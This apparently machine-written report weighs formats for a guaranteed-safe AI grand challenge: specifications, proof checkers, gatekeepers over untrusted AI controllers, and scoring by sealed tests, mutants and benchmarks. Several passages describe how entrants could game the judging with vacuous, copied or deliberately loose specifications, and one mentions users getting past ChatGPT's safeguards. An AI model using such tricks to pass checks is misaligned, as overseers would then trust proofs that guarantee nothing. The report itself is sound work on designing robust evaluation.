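# Candidate formats for a grand challenge in provable or guaranteed-safe AI

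## What a challenge in guaranteed-safe AI has to settle

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to give mathematical guarantees about how an AI system behaves. Its methods come mostly from formal verification, which uses computer-checked proofs to show that a program or circuit does what a precise description requires. Chip designers and builders of aircraft controllers already use such proofs, but AI systems are a newer and harder case. A grand challenge is a hard, checkable public goal that draws many teams to work on it, sometimes for a prize. Whoever sets one in this field has to say what entrants must guarantee and how a judge would recognise success, so they need to know what goes into a guarantee.

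### The parts of a guarantee

The term "guaranteed safe AI" comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contrasts the approach with testing, which AI developers mostly rely on. Testers can find bad behaviour, but they cannot show that none remains. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A million miles without a failure gives good reason to expect a self-driving car to fail less than once per million miles, as long as other drivers keep behaving as they did during the trial.

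Dalrymple and colleagues build a guarantee from three components. The specification is a formal statement of which behaviours of the system are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Without one, a specification can cover only a program's inputs and outputs, and most harms occur beyond those. The verifier supplies evidence that the system meets the specification within the world model. The strongest evidence is a proof that no run of the system, on any input, breaks the specification. A weaker form is a proven bound, P(violation) ≤ δ, where the probability is defined relative to the world model. Their definition also allows estimates that converge on the true risk only as computing time grows without limit, but these would be of little use to a judge who must decide by a deadline.

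"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the world model, the specification and the verifier on separate scales. World models range from none, through trained black-box simulators and causal models fully audited by human experts, to models proved to be faithful simplifications of physical law. Specifications range from a panel of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people want, which nobody expects soon. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3 of 7. For the verifier, ad hoc testing is level 1 of 10 and a sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9. According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A sponsor could reasonably set a minimum level for entries on each scale, because a first-rate proof about a poor world model is easy to mistake for a strong result.

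### A pump that must never overfill a tank

In a simple example, a tank holds 1,000 litres and a pump adds at most 5 litres a second. Once a second, a controller reads a gauge that is accurate to within 10 litres and switches the pump on or off for the next second. People draw water whenever they like, and only the pump adds any. These facts make up the world model. The specification is that the level never exceeds 1,000 litres. The controller's rule is to run the pump only if the gauge reads 985 litres or less.

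The proof is by induction. Suppose the tank is within its limit at the start of some second. If the pump is off, the level cannot rise, so the tank is still within its limit a second later. If the pump is on, the gauge read at most 985, so the true level was at most 995, and one second of pumping brings it to at most 1,000. A tank that starts within its limit therefore always stays within it. The proof covers every possible pattern of water use, so it requires no forecast of how much people will draw. Computer scientists call this approach nondeterminism, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for modelling unpredictable human behaviour.

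If the gauge sticks at 400, the pump keeps running and the tank overflows. The theorem remains true, because it covers only a gauge that is never more than 10 litres out. Rain through an open hatch or a relay welded shut would have the same effect. Engineers can quantify this uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, then by a formula in the same paper the system meets its specification over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-second steps, n is about 31.5 million for a year. If ε is one in a billion, the pump's guarantee holds for the year with a probability of at least about 97%. If ε is one in a million, the lower bound is practically zero, even though the proof is the same. A proof cannot replace the maintenance records and engineering judgement used to estimate ε.

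The specification also has a gap, because a controller that never starts the pump satisfies it but leaves everybody without water. Proof cannot establish a specification's adequacy, which is how well it matches what the people concerned want. Hoare, Misra and colleagues (2007), who are strong advocates of verification, concede in *The Verified Software Initiative* that no one can verify requirements against a customer's informal needs, though writing the requirements down formally brings a good deal of clarity.

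The pump can also illustrate a gatekeeper, a component that allows an AI system's proposed action only if the action is shown to meet the specification. Suppose that a neural network schedules the pumping for when electricity is cheap, and that nobody understands how it arrives at its schedule. Each time the network proposes to pump, the gatekeeper compares the reading with the 985-litre limit and blocks the command if the reading is too high. The proof still holds because it doesn't depend on where the proposals come from. After a refusal the pump stays off, but a car at speed cannot just switch off its controller, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state, and for monitors that watch for signs that the world model no longer fits the real system.

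### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

The pump's proof fits in a paragraph, but proofs about real programs can be far too long for anyone to read, and an AI system may have written them. This need not matter, and Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, build on that to make a proposal that is narrower and more radical than the 2024 framework. They want powerful AI to be deployed only as proof-carrying code, meaning software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification, and they want hardware that refuses to run anything else. Neural networks would help to discover the algorithms and write the programs, but the deployed software would generally not be a neural network, because Tegmark and Omohundro think the internals of language models are too messy to verify. The 2024 framework leaves open how the AI system was made and accepts bounds on probability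 as well as proofs.

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. Finding such a list may take an enormous search, but a program can check it by going down the lines and confirming that each step is legal. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python, short enough for a person to read, and whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. If the checker is correct, it passes only valid proofs, even when their author is careless or hostile. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker".

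An entrant can still cheat the checker by proving a slightly different theorem or adding a convenient axiom, so the organiser should fix the exact statement and the permitted axioms before anyone starts. Even then, the guarantee depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. It includes the checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine code, the hardware, and assumptions like the pump's 10-litre gauge. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by interfering with the physical properties of the chips they run on. Where someone may be trying to cause a failure, the assumptions must also include a threat model, which lists what the attacker can and cannot do.

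Tegmark and Omohundro propose shrinking the trusted base by extending proofs to chips, sensors and tamper detectors. They also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof, so if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a proof rules out every attack that the axioms describe but no others. The models in Gödel's theorem are mathematical structures that satisfy the axioms, and for the tank above, none of them contains a stuck gauge.

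Researchers disagree about how far such axioms can cover physical things. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, suggest a project to build a mechanical lock that provably no one can pick. A commenter on their post, who had declined to be a co-author of the 2024 framework paper, called the lock a "beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that by the end of 2026 either nobody would have tried to build it or the attempt would have failed because of the design, the manufacturing or someone picking the lock. The commenter also objected more broadly that safety is a property of a whole system, including its social surroundings, and that nobody knows how to write a specification for, say, a biology laboratory that blocks dangerous work without blocking research on defences. This objection is strongest against broad claims and much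 weaker against claims about a pump or a sorting routine.

### The verifying compiler

Verification researchers have set themselves a grand challenge before. In *The Verifying Compiler* (January 2003), Tony Hoare, then at Microsoft Research, revived an idea that he traced to Alan Turing in 1949 and that the field had abandoned in the 1970s. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a machine can run. Hoare wanted one that would also use mathematical reasoning to check that the program was correct before it ran. It would judge correctness against assertions, which are statements in the program's text of what must be true at a given point.

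He described a grand challenge as a commitment by a large part of a research community to a common goal that it judges valuable and achievable within a predicted time, perhaps with a thousand person-years of work over ten years or more. He gave seventeen criteria and did not expect any challenge to meet them all. Some concern the spirit of the challenge, such as that the goal should astonish. A designer can use the more practical ones, which require intermediate goals and a clear measure of success that anyone can apply at any time. Researchers must also understand why earlier attempts failed and now be able to overcome those causes, and the work should be worth having even if the project as a whole fails.

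Hoare's own proposal would count as a success once the compiler was a standard tool in some widely used programming toolset and had checked structural integrity, security and similar properties across millions of lines of open-source code, with deeper proofs for the critical parts. Rival proof tools also had to have confirmed the results. Hoare proposed to track progress by the number of lines verified, by how much the annotations covered (from structural integrity up to a total specification) and by how the checking was done (from testing up to full automation). He expected that many proofs would fail only because someone had left out an obvious precondition, and that many details of how software interacts with people or devices would not be worth formalising.

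Money played little part in this challenge. The University of Texas at Austin's *Verified Software The Next Steps*, a set of slides from the same movement, says a grand challenge is not "a call for proposals" or "a specially funded programme of research". Two years after the proposal, *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research* (Hoare, 2005) gave the field fifteen years to finish, and the 2007 manifesto laid out a fifteen-year programme of theory, tools and realistic verified programs.

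Woodcock (2019), in *Verification Challenges*, reviews the British effort, which he and Hoare championed. He lists seven pilot projects, including a cardiac pacemaker, a file store for NASA and the core of Microsoft's Hyper-V, which is about 100,000 lines of C. The most instructive for a challenge designer is Mondex, an electronic purse on a smart card. In 1996 a consortium around the bank NatWest had produced 400 pages of specification, design and handwritten proof for it. The proof exposed a bug in a secondary protocol, and outside evaluators then found an unjustified assumption in the proof. Mechanising the whole proof at a reasonable cost was not possible at the time. After a sanitised version of the documents became public, research groups took up Mondex as a common problem, and Woodcock lists eighteen methods and tools they tried on it.

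His account is harder to use for judging whether the challenge succeeded. He reports citations, fellowships, awards and a list of firms using formal methods that grew from a handful in 2002 to dozens in 2019. He also counts as impact the £2.3 billion value of a British spectrum auction, which was the subject of one pilot. He gives no total for the lines of code verified, the measure Hoare had chosen. The tools clearly improved and industry adopted them, but firms such as Intel and Amazon had their own reasons to want correct chips and software, so it is unclear how much of this the challenge caused. A sponsor who wants to know at the end whether the funding achieved its aim needs a judge who measures progress from the start.

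### Decisions for the designer

Six decisions follow, and the order matters because each narrows the ones after it.

1. The claim to be guaranteed. The examples in Dalrymple and colleagues run from translating C programs into the language Rust, with proof that both versions behave alike, to stabilising the climate. A judge can state today what a correct translation is. Nobody can yet do that for the climate, or for a household robot that must let no harm come to people.

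2. Who writes the specification. Entrants who write their own can choose one that is easy to satisfy, like the pump that never runs. If the organiser writes it, a single mistake spoils every entry at once. Either way someone has to test the specification itself, for instance by seeing whether it rejects programs that are broken on purpose.

3. How entries are scored. A proof checker returns yes or no, which is admirably clear but does not rank two entries that both pass. The designer may want to count the tasks solved, the cost of each proof, the size of the trusted base, or how much useful work a gatekeeper still allows.

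4. How close the test is to real use. A simulated tank is cheap, and every entrant gets the same one. It also has no stuck gauges unless someone thought to put them in.

5. What is published. Mondex became a shared problem only because its documents were public. For a machine that must refuse to synthesise dangerous DNA, the published specification might itself serve as a guide to what is dangerous.

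6. Who pays, and for what. Hoare's challenge began without special funds, yet one of the lessons that Woodcock drew was that leading such an effort has to be somebody's day job. A prize leaves the cost of failure with the entrants, while a grant puts it on the sponsor.

The main candidates are four formats. In verified code generation at scale (vericoding), entrants' AI systems receive hundreds or thousands of formal specifications and must return programs with machine-checked proofs. In a verified gatekeeper challenge, entrants build the component that stands between an untrusted AI controller and a simulated physical system, such as a power grid or a water network. A counterexample bounty pays anyone who produces a reproducible case in which a claimed guarantee fails, or holds only because its specification or assumptions are wrong. In repeated rounds of building and attacking, a blue team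 builds a system and proves it safe, an independent red team tries to break it, and the blue team repairs what broke before the next round.

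## How to score whether a specification says the right thing

A proof checker would pass the pump controller that never starts the pump. Only people can tell that the controller's specification leaves something out, because what they want has no formal version until someone writes one. This makes the specification the hardest part of a challenge to score, whoever writes it.

### What only the user knows

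*Intent Formalization* (2026), by Lahiri of Microsoft Research, illustrates the problem for AI-written software with a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], some people would expect [1,2,3,4], while others would want every repeated number gone, which leaves [1,3,4]. A language model picks one reading and returns code that looks right. Programmers who read every line had some chance of noticing the wrong choice, but AI systems now produce code faster than anyone can review it.

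Lahiri therefore wants AI systems to translate a request into statements that a machine can check. He calls this intent formalization. The statements can be a few tests, or a full logical specification that a verifier checks for all inputs. Even partial ones are useful. In a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, conditions that language models wrote for function outputs caught one in eight.

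Scoring a specification is hard because, in Lahiri's words, "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". He proposes using automatic measures in place of the user where possible, and asking the user a few well-chosen questions for the rest. Much of his evidence comes from his own group's tools, mostly on short, self-contained functions. He leaves open what a specification should look like for software with side effects or concurrency.

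Cryptographers have faced the same problem for longer. A reader of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* who had worked on provable security objected that proofs in that field often fail in practice because either the proof or the formal definition of security is wrong. For example, a definition might let the attacker read every encrypted message but not measure how long the device takes to run. A real attacker who times the device may then recover the key, even though the theorem is true. The reader added that cryptographers needed decades to refine definitions of much simpler things than AI safety.

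Omohundro replied that society will need automated defences against AI-driven attacks anyway, and that attackers will probably get round any rules that nobody has formalised and proved robust. That is a good reason to write specifications, but it does not answer the objection. A judge can test a specification only against wrong behaviours that somebody has thought of and can express in the specification's vocabulary. For most sorting routines, only inputs and outputs matter, but an encryption device can also leak its key through timing, which a specification of inputs and outputs leaves out. A high score therefore means more for a sorting routine than for an encryption device.

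### Two rates and a sorting routine

A behaviour here is an input paired with an output. A judge collects correct and wrong behaviours, then measures the specification's acceptance rate, which is the share of correct behaviours it accepts, and its rejection rate, which is the share of wrong behaviours it rejects.

Researchers often call these properties soundness and completeness, but they disagree about which is which, so contest rules should avoid both words. For Lahiri, a sound specification accepts correct behaviour and a complete one rejects wrong behaviour. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks, does the reverse, calling a specification sound if it admits only correct programs and complete if it admits all correct programs.

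Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the input is [3,1,2]. The table lists the correct output and six wrong ones, and shows which of them each of three specifications accepts.

| Output | "The output is ordered" | "The output is a rearrangement of the input" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] (correct) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [3,1,2] | rejects | accepts | rejects |
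| [2,1,3] | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| [] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1,2] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1,1,2,3] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1,2,4] | accepts | rejects | rejects |

The specification "the output is ordered" rejects 2 of the 6 wrong outputs. A program that always returns the empty list would meet it, and a short, valid proof would show that it does. Adding "the output is a rearrangement of the input" makes the specification reject all 6.

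Suppose an entrant writes "strictly increasing" instead of "ordered" and keeps the condition about rearrangement. For the input [3,1,2], this specification accepts the correct output and rejects all others. But for [2,1,2], it rejects the correct output, [1,2,2], because the second 2 is no larger than the first. No other output meets it either, so no program can satisfy this specification on all inputs. A judge who tested it only on lists without repeated numbers would give it full marks.

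The share of correct behaviours a specification accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects should stay separate. Averaging them would give 50% both to a specification that allows everything and to one that allows nothing, though both are useless. It makes more sense to require first that a specification accept every correct behaviour, since wrongly rejecting even one shows an error, and then to rank entries by the share of wrong behaviours they reject.

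A specification usually also states which inputs it covers, and this part needs its own tests. One VERINA task is to remove the element at position k from a list, counting from zero, so k must be less than the length of the list. A specification that requires k to be less than the length minus one leaves out the last element, so a program could mishandle that case and still have a valid proof.

The rates are estimates from a sample. A specification that accepts a quarter of the wrong outputs the judge might draw will still reject all ten in a sample of ten about one time in eighteen. To be 95% confident that a specification accepts fewer than 1% of them, the judge needs about 300 independent draws, all of which the specification rejects. That confidence applies only to the kinds of wrong output the judge knew how to generate.

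### Sealed tests

The most direct way to measure the rates is to prepare correct and wrong behaviours in secret, then check each specification against them after entries close. Each check is quick if a computer can evaluate the specification. But many specifications contain phrases like "for every number" that cover infinitely many cases, so a person or program has to prove that the specification accepts a given input and output.

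In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built COINS, a scorer of this kind that works with Rocq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Six language models each wrote a specification for each of the 164 short programming exercises in HumanEval, a public set. The exercises came with an average of 756 correct behaviours per exercise and ten wrong ones. A specification succeeded if it was valid Rocq, an AI prover proved that it accepted every correct behaviour, and the prover found no proof that it accepted a wrong one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the exercises and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on about 1%.

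These scores partly measure the prover's ability. Yang and colleagues also had experts write and cross-check a specification for every exercise, which took several person-weeks. The same prover, Gemini, could prove acceptance of all the correct behaviours for only 50 of the 164 expert specifications. An entrant with excellent specifications might therefore have scored about 30%. Yang and colleagues point out that a successful proof is reliable evidence, but a proof attempt may fail because of either the specification or the prover.

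For all six models, every specification that passed on the correct behaviours also passed on the wrong ones, so testing the wrong ones did not change the results. Yang and colleagues conclude that for simple exercises, a specification that survives hundreds of tests is usually precise. But a loose specification could also pass because of a mistake by the prover. The procedure first asked the prover whether the specification accepted the wrong behaviour, and if it answered no, nobody attempted a proof.

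Ye and colleagues handle uncertainty more carefully. Their evaluator first tries to prove that the entrant's specification agrees with a reference specification. If that fails, it tests them on concrete cases (a median of 5 correct and 12 wrong behaviours per task) and searches automatically for counterexamples. The possible verdicts are "agree", "disagree", "might agree" and "unknown". The score is a range, with every unknown counted as a failure at the lower end and as a success at the upper end. In 2025 the best model they tried, OpenAI's o3, wrote specifications that did well on both rates for 52.3% of the tasks.

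Sealed tests mostly require computing time and careful preparation. The COINS experiments took more than 100,000 proof attempts. If the tests leak, an entrant can submit a specification that lists the right output for each tested input and allows anything elsewhere. Exercises from public sets like HumanEval carry a similar risk because a model may have seen the answers in training. Under COINS, a specification also loses marks for looseness only if the prover can prove it loose, so an entrant could write one whose looseness is hard to prove. A judge could close this loophole by freezing the specifications, revealing the tests and giving entrants a few days to prove that their specifications reject the wrong behaviours.

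### Hidden mutants

Instead of inventing wrong outputs, an organiser can deliberately break a correct program and check whether the specification rules out the broken version. Certora, which makes verification tools for smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain), has paid contestants on this basis for several years. Contestants write rules that the contract must obey, and Certora's prover checks whether it does.

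The judges first run each contestant's rules on the original contract, and every rule must pass. They then run the rules on each mutant, a copy of the contract with one deliberate fault. The contestant catches a mutant if at least one rule fails on it.

Code4rena's *Blockswap Formal Verification Contest with Certora* (2023) gives the full terms of a two-week contest with $30,000 in prizes. The organisers published some mutants at the start, so that contestants could test their rules, and released others only after the deadline. Anyone who changed their rules after that without permission was disqualified. The organisers set aside 10% of the money for everyone who caught the public mutants, 35% for those who caught hidden ones and 55% for those who found real bugs in the contract. If nobody found a real bug, that share went to the other two pools.

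If n contestants caught a hidden mutant worth X points, they split X × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ points equally, so a sole finder received X and each of five finders received about 0.13X. Code4rena says the discount is meant to stop people from entering under several names. It deters a sole finder, who would get only 0.9X in total from two accounts. But if one other contestant has caught the same mutant, a second account raises the cheat's share from 0.45X to 0.54X. A sponsor who copies the formula should therefore also check identities.

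Certora (2025) reports two later contests, together worth $40,000, on contracts written in Rust. In one, 21 people wrote 996 rules, of which 229 caught at least one mutant. In the other, 26 people wrote 1,627 rules, of which 456 did. Roughly three-quarters of the rules caught no mutants, even though contestants were competing for money. Some of those rules may guard against faults that the organisers didn't plant, but a judge who only counted proved rules would have paid for all of them.

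The successful rules that Certora highlights tend to be broad. One rule, which caught three mutants, requires that a deposit followed by an equal withdrawal leave a pool's assets unchanged. In *Practical Guide to Certora Formal Verification Contests*, Zoid, who has entered nine of these contests and led the rankings, also recommends stating general properties because they catch many kinds of faults. He describes a newer division of the prize money, with 10% for public mutants, 20% for real bugs and 70% for hidden mutants.

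The easiest way to cheat is to copy the program into the specification. A rule that says "the contract does exactly what this code does" fails on every mutant whose behaviour differs, but it doesn't test whether the original code was right. Certora discourages such rules and, in at least one contest, reserved the right to disqualify mutants that only low-quality rules caught. Another trick is to write a rule whose assumptions contradict each other, which holds for any program because the assumptions can never all be met. The Blockswap organisers told contestants to run an automatic check for this and did not count rules that failed it.

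This method needs a working program to break, and people who know what realistic faults look like. A tool can easily make simple mutants by swapping a plus for a minus or deleting a line, but these may look nothing like the faults that matter. Lahiri notes that mutations should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems actually make. The organiser also has to remove harmless mutants. For instance, if a program sorts plain numbers, a mutant that swaps two equal numbers gives the same output. The separate payment for real bugs is important because the original program is the standard, so a safeguard that its programmers forgot is missing from all the mutants too.

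### Equivalence to a sealed reference

A stricter judge can require a proof that the entrant's specification means the same as a secret reference specification. Such a proof covers every input, which removes sampling error. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a benchmark of 161 HumanEval exercises in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. Writing each reference specification took 25 minutes on average, and a colleague's review took another 15.

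That was too little. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI agents review the whole benchmark and argue, with counterexamples, against any reference they thought was wrong. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references. Sosso and colleagues sent each finding to Thakur and colleagues, who accepted all of them. An earlier check using automated testing had flagged only 18 exercises as defective.

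Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contained mistakes in using Lean. The most common was writing "P and Q" where the meaning was "if P then Q". For example, no output can satisfy "the list is not empty and the output is its largest element" when the list is empty. Another 21 faulty references came from misreading the exercise description. Two more exercises were impossible because a correct solution would require settling an open problem in mathematics.

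Proving programs correct did not reliably expose these errors. The strongest agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, noticed only about half of the faulty reference specifications when it wrote programs to satisfy them. For 34 others, it produced a program and a valid proof that the program met the faulty specification. An organiser therefore cannot treat successful proofs as evidence that the specifications are good. High success rates on ready-made specifications, such as the 82% that *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports for the language Dafny, do not show whether the specifications are right.

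The method also penalises reasonable answers. On the 80 exercises with sound references, the same agent wrote a defensible specification for 77 but could prove only 61 equivalent to the reference. The agent judged what was defensible, though Sosso and colleagues inspected its reasoning. For 13 exercises no attempt matched the reference, because the description allowed more than one reading. Asking the agent to list every admissible reading hardly helped, since only 15 of the 290 further specifications it wrote for 105 exercises matched.

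The equivalence theorem in CLEVER also has a logical flaw. It states that a program meets specification A on all inputs exactly when it meets specification B on all inputs. If no program can meet either specification, the theorem is true however much A and B differ. The "strictly increasing" sorting specification would count as equivalent to "the output is both empty and not empty". Sosso and colleagues found two such equivalences among the proofs. They suggest comparing the specifications for each input separately, or requiring a program that provably meets each one.

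An entrant who obtains the reference can copy it, so it is unwise to reuse references across rounds or to let the people who wrote them advise a team.

### Comparing specifications written independently

Because a reference specification can be wrong, the organiser can commission two from teams working separately and search for inputs and outputs on which they differ. Suppose that, for the sorting task, one team writes "ordered and a rearrangement of the input" and the other writes "strictly increasing and a rearrangement of the input". A search would soon find that only the first allows [2,1,2] to become [1,2,2]. Anyone who wants a sorting routine can decide whether that output is correct without reading any logic.

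Trying to prove that independent specifications are equivalent is less productive than searching for inputs on which they disagree. Yang and colleagues compared specifications by experts with specifications by language models on 29 exercises where both had passed the earlier tests, and could prove equivalence for only 9. The other 20 pairs may differ in meaning, or the prover may have been too weak. A concrete disagreement is much more useful to a judge than a failed proof, because it shows which case people have to decide. Sosso and colleagues found that competing readings differed most often about inputs at the edge of what the task allows, so a search should start there.

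Agreement between two specifications is limited evidence that they are right, because both can contain the same mistake. This was true of some of the few specifications that agents proved equivalent to faulty CLEVER references. Two teams that use the same language model may well misread a task in the same way, and entrants could also agree on a weak specification in advance. The organiser should therefore choose the teams and make sure that they use different models and tools. Using two teams roughly doubles the cost of writing specifications, but the extra money is probably well spent if 40 minutes per task produced references that were arguably wrong half the time.

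### Asking the users

Somebody eventually has to ask the people whose wishes the specification should express, but showing them formulas is a poor way to do it. Lahiri describes a case in which expert reviewers gave the label "strong" to a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. The reviewers had missed that an empty result always satisfies both conditions. Automatic tests in the same evaluation found three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human reviewers had missed.

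People do better with concrete cases. Lahiri and colleagues built a tool called TiCoder that generates several programs from a request, looks for inputs on which the programs give different outputs, and asks the user which outputs are right. If the request is for the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. The user can answer yes, no or undefined. A "no" here means that each shared element should appear only once, and the tool discards the programs that return [2,2].

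In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% without the tool to 84% with it, and the developers found the work less demanding. This is encouraging, but the study was small, used benchmark exercises, and had developers judge programs rather than logical specifications. The gain may not be as large for power grid operators, who would have to judge sequences of events lasting minutes or hours.

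Users' time is the main constraint, so the judge should ask them about cases where specifications disagree. Entrants must not choose the questions, because they would pick easy cases on which their own specification does well. Reviewers can also start approving everything, and mixing in some cases with known answers shows whether they are still paying attention. Where users disagree with each other, there is a real conflict about what the system should do, and the organiser should settle it in the task description before the contest begins.

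### A procedure for the judge

The methods have different weaknesses, so a judge can combine them. Applying them in the following order reserves human work for the cases that need it.

1. Settle the task in plain language. Two teams, working separately, write a specification from the description. The organiser searches for cases on which they disagree, asks users about them and rewrites the description until it answers each one. It should also fix the format of inputs and outputs and say what happens with empty lists, repeated values and other edge cases.

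2. Prepare the sealed material. This includes correct behaviours that cover the edge cases, several hundred wrong behaviours or mutants, and a reference specification. Some of the wrong behaviours should come from mistakes that people and AI systems have really made. A few public examples let entrants test their tools. The organiser publishes a digital fingerprint of the sealed files, so that everyone can later confirm that nobody changed them. Sosso and colleagues did this with the solutions that they withheld to keep them out of training data.

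3. Freeze the entries and remove empty ones. Each specification must come with a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, which rules out specifications that nothing can satisfy. Reviewers reject a specification that merely copies a program or lists answers.

4. Measure acceptance. If a specification provably rejects a behaviour that the organiser listed as correct, a person checks whether the list is wrong. If the list is right, the entry fails.

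5. Measure rejection. The judge opens the wrong behaviours, and entrants have a fixed time to supply any missing proofs but may not touch their specifications. Suppose that out of 300 wrong behaviours a specification provably rejects 270 and provably accepts 12, and nobody can settle the other 18. Its rejection rate is then between 90% and 96%. The judge ranks entries by the lower figure, so that obscure specifications gain nothing.

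6. Put the remaining disagreements to users. The judge looks for cases on which the leading entries differ from the reference or from each other, and shows them to users without saying which entry gives which answer. If the users side with an entrant against the reference, the judge corrects the reference and rescores everybody.

7. Publish the results along with the opened tests, both rates, the unsettled cases and the users' decisions. Outsiders can then look for errors that the judge missed, and a sponsor can pay them for each one they find. The next round needs new sealed material, to which the organiser should add every error found in this one.

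## Verified code generation at scale

Once a judge trusts a specification, a proof checker can do most of the remaining judging. In verified code generation, or vericoding, this means nobody has to read the code that the entrants' AI systems write. Researchers have already run the format at large scale, so a sponsor can see where it works and where its scores stop being informative.

### From task to verdict

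One task in the vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues is to add two binary numbers. Each number is a list of 0s and 1s with the smallest digit first, so [1,1] means 3 and [0,0,1] means 4. The specification requires that, for any two valid lists, the function return a valid list whose value is the sum of their values. The task file has gaps for the function and the proof. An entrant's system fills both and can add helper functions and lemmas, which are smaller theorems used in the main proof.

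A script then searches the entrant's text for known ways of bypassing the checker, inserts the text into the original file and runs the checker. If the checker rejects the result, the system gets the error messages and can try again. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts on most tasks. In a contest, the organiser would also run the accepted programs, then weight them by how hard the task was, how fast the program runs and how useful it is.

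The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Dafny and Verus (an extension of Rust) leave much of the proving to an automatic solver, while in Lean the author writes more of the proof. In 2025, 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks were solved by at least one of nine language models. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, which is a fairer baseline for a contest that ranks single systems.

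Task quality also affects the scores. The Lean figure leaves out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the nine models together solved 42%. Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. About a quarter of these solutions therefore proved something other than what the task's author intended.

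### How soon a task set runs out

By May 2026, GPT-5.4 could solve nearly all of the better Lean tasks. Yao's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), used 423 of them, leaving out groups whose specifications came from informal text, Python code or scraped repositories. Under roughly the original procedure, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, only slightly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in 2025. Yao then let the model reason before answering, build on its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. With these changes, it solved 60.3% of the tasks with ten model calls per task and 95.0% with fifty.

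Yao calls the benchmark effectively saturated, which is a little strong because the result covers only part of it and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached only 57.0%. But the speed of the change should worry anyone planning a two-year contest. Most of the gain came from a better way of running the model, which any entrant can copy. Ten calls on all 423 tasks cost only about $65 at list prices, if the provider stores and reuses earlier text perfectly.

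A small trial can also make tasks look harder than they are. On the 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, GPT-5.4 had solved 20 after twenty calls, and progress was slow. After thirty calls, it had solved 42. An organiser who stopped the trial after twenty calls would have set aside far too much prize money for these tasks. Trials should therefore use a much larger computing budget than the organiser expects from entrants, and the rules should give every entrant the same budget.

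Other benchmarks are nearly solved too. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson et al., 2026) reports a system that completes the proofs for 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, an older benchmark. The paper also introduces a set of 250 harder problems from programming competitions.

The mathematics benchmark MiniF2F is an even clearer warning of how quickly a benchmark can become too easy for AI. It is a set of olympiad-level problems written in formal languages so that a computer can check the proofs. The best AI system solved about 50% of it in mid-2024, according to Bursuc and colleagues, and a system called Seed-Prover scored 99.6% in August 2025.

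The remedy is to plan increasingly hard targets from the start. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), asks for a "tractability ladder", in which early targets are useful in themselves and build the skills and tools for later ones. A contest could set the rule for moving up the ladder in advance. For example, when any entry solves 80% of a rung within the standard computing budget, that rung becomes an entrance test and the prize money moves to the next. Each new round should keep a few old tasks so that results remain comparable, and the top rung should be out of reach at launch.

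A ladder takes more work to prepare than a fixed set of tasks, because somebody has to write and test specifications for rungs that nobody may reach. The organiser also has to decide how to make each new rung harder. Adding more tasks of the same kind will not help for long, but having entrants write the specification or asking for much larger programs will.

### When entrants write the specification

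If the organiser supplies the specification, the score measures programming and proving. If entrants receive only a request in ordinary language, it also measures whether their systems understand what people want. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) compared these two formats using the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 500 real issues (user reports of bugs or missing features) from open-source Python projects. Ma and colleagues used AI agents to write a formal specification of the repaired behaviour for each issue, and put each specification through a long series of checks. The table shows how often the model's repairs passed the projects' hidden tests, with ranges covering three verification tools.

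| What the model received | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| The issue, a verifier and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue and the location of the code to change | 88.2% |
| The issue, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

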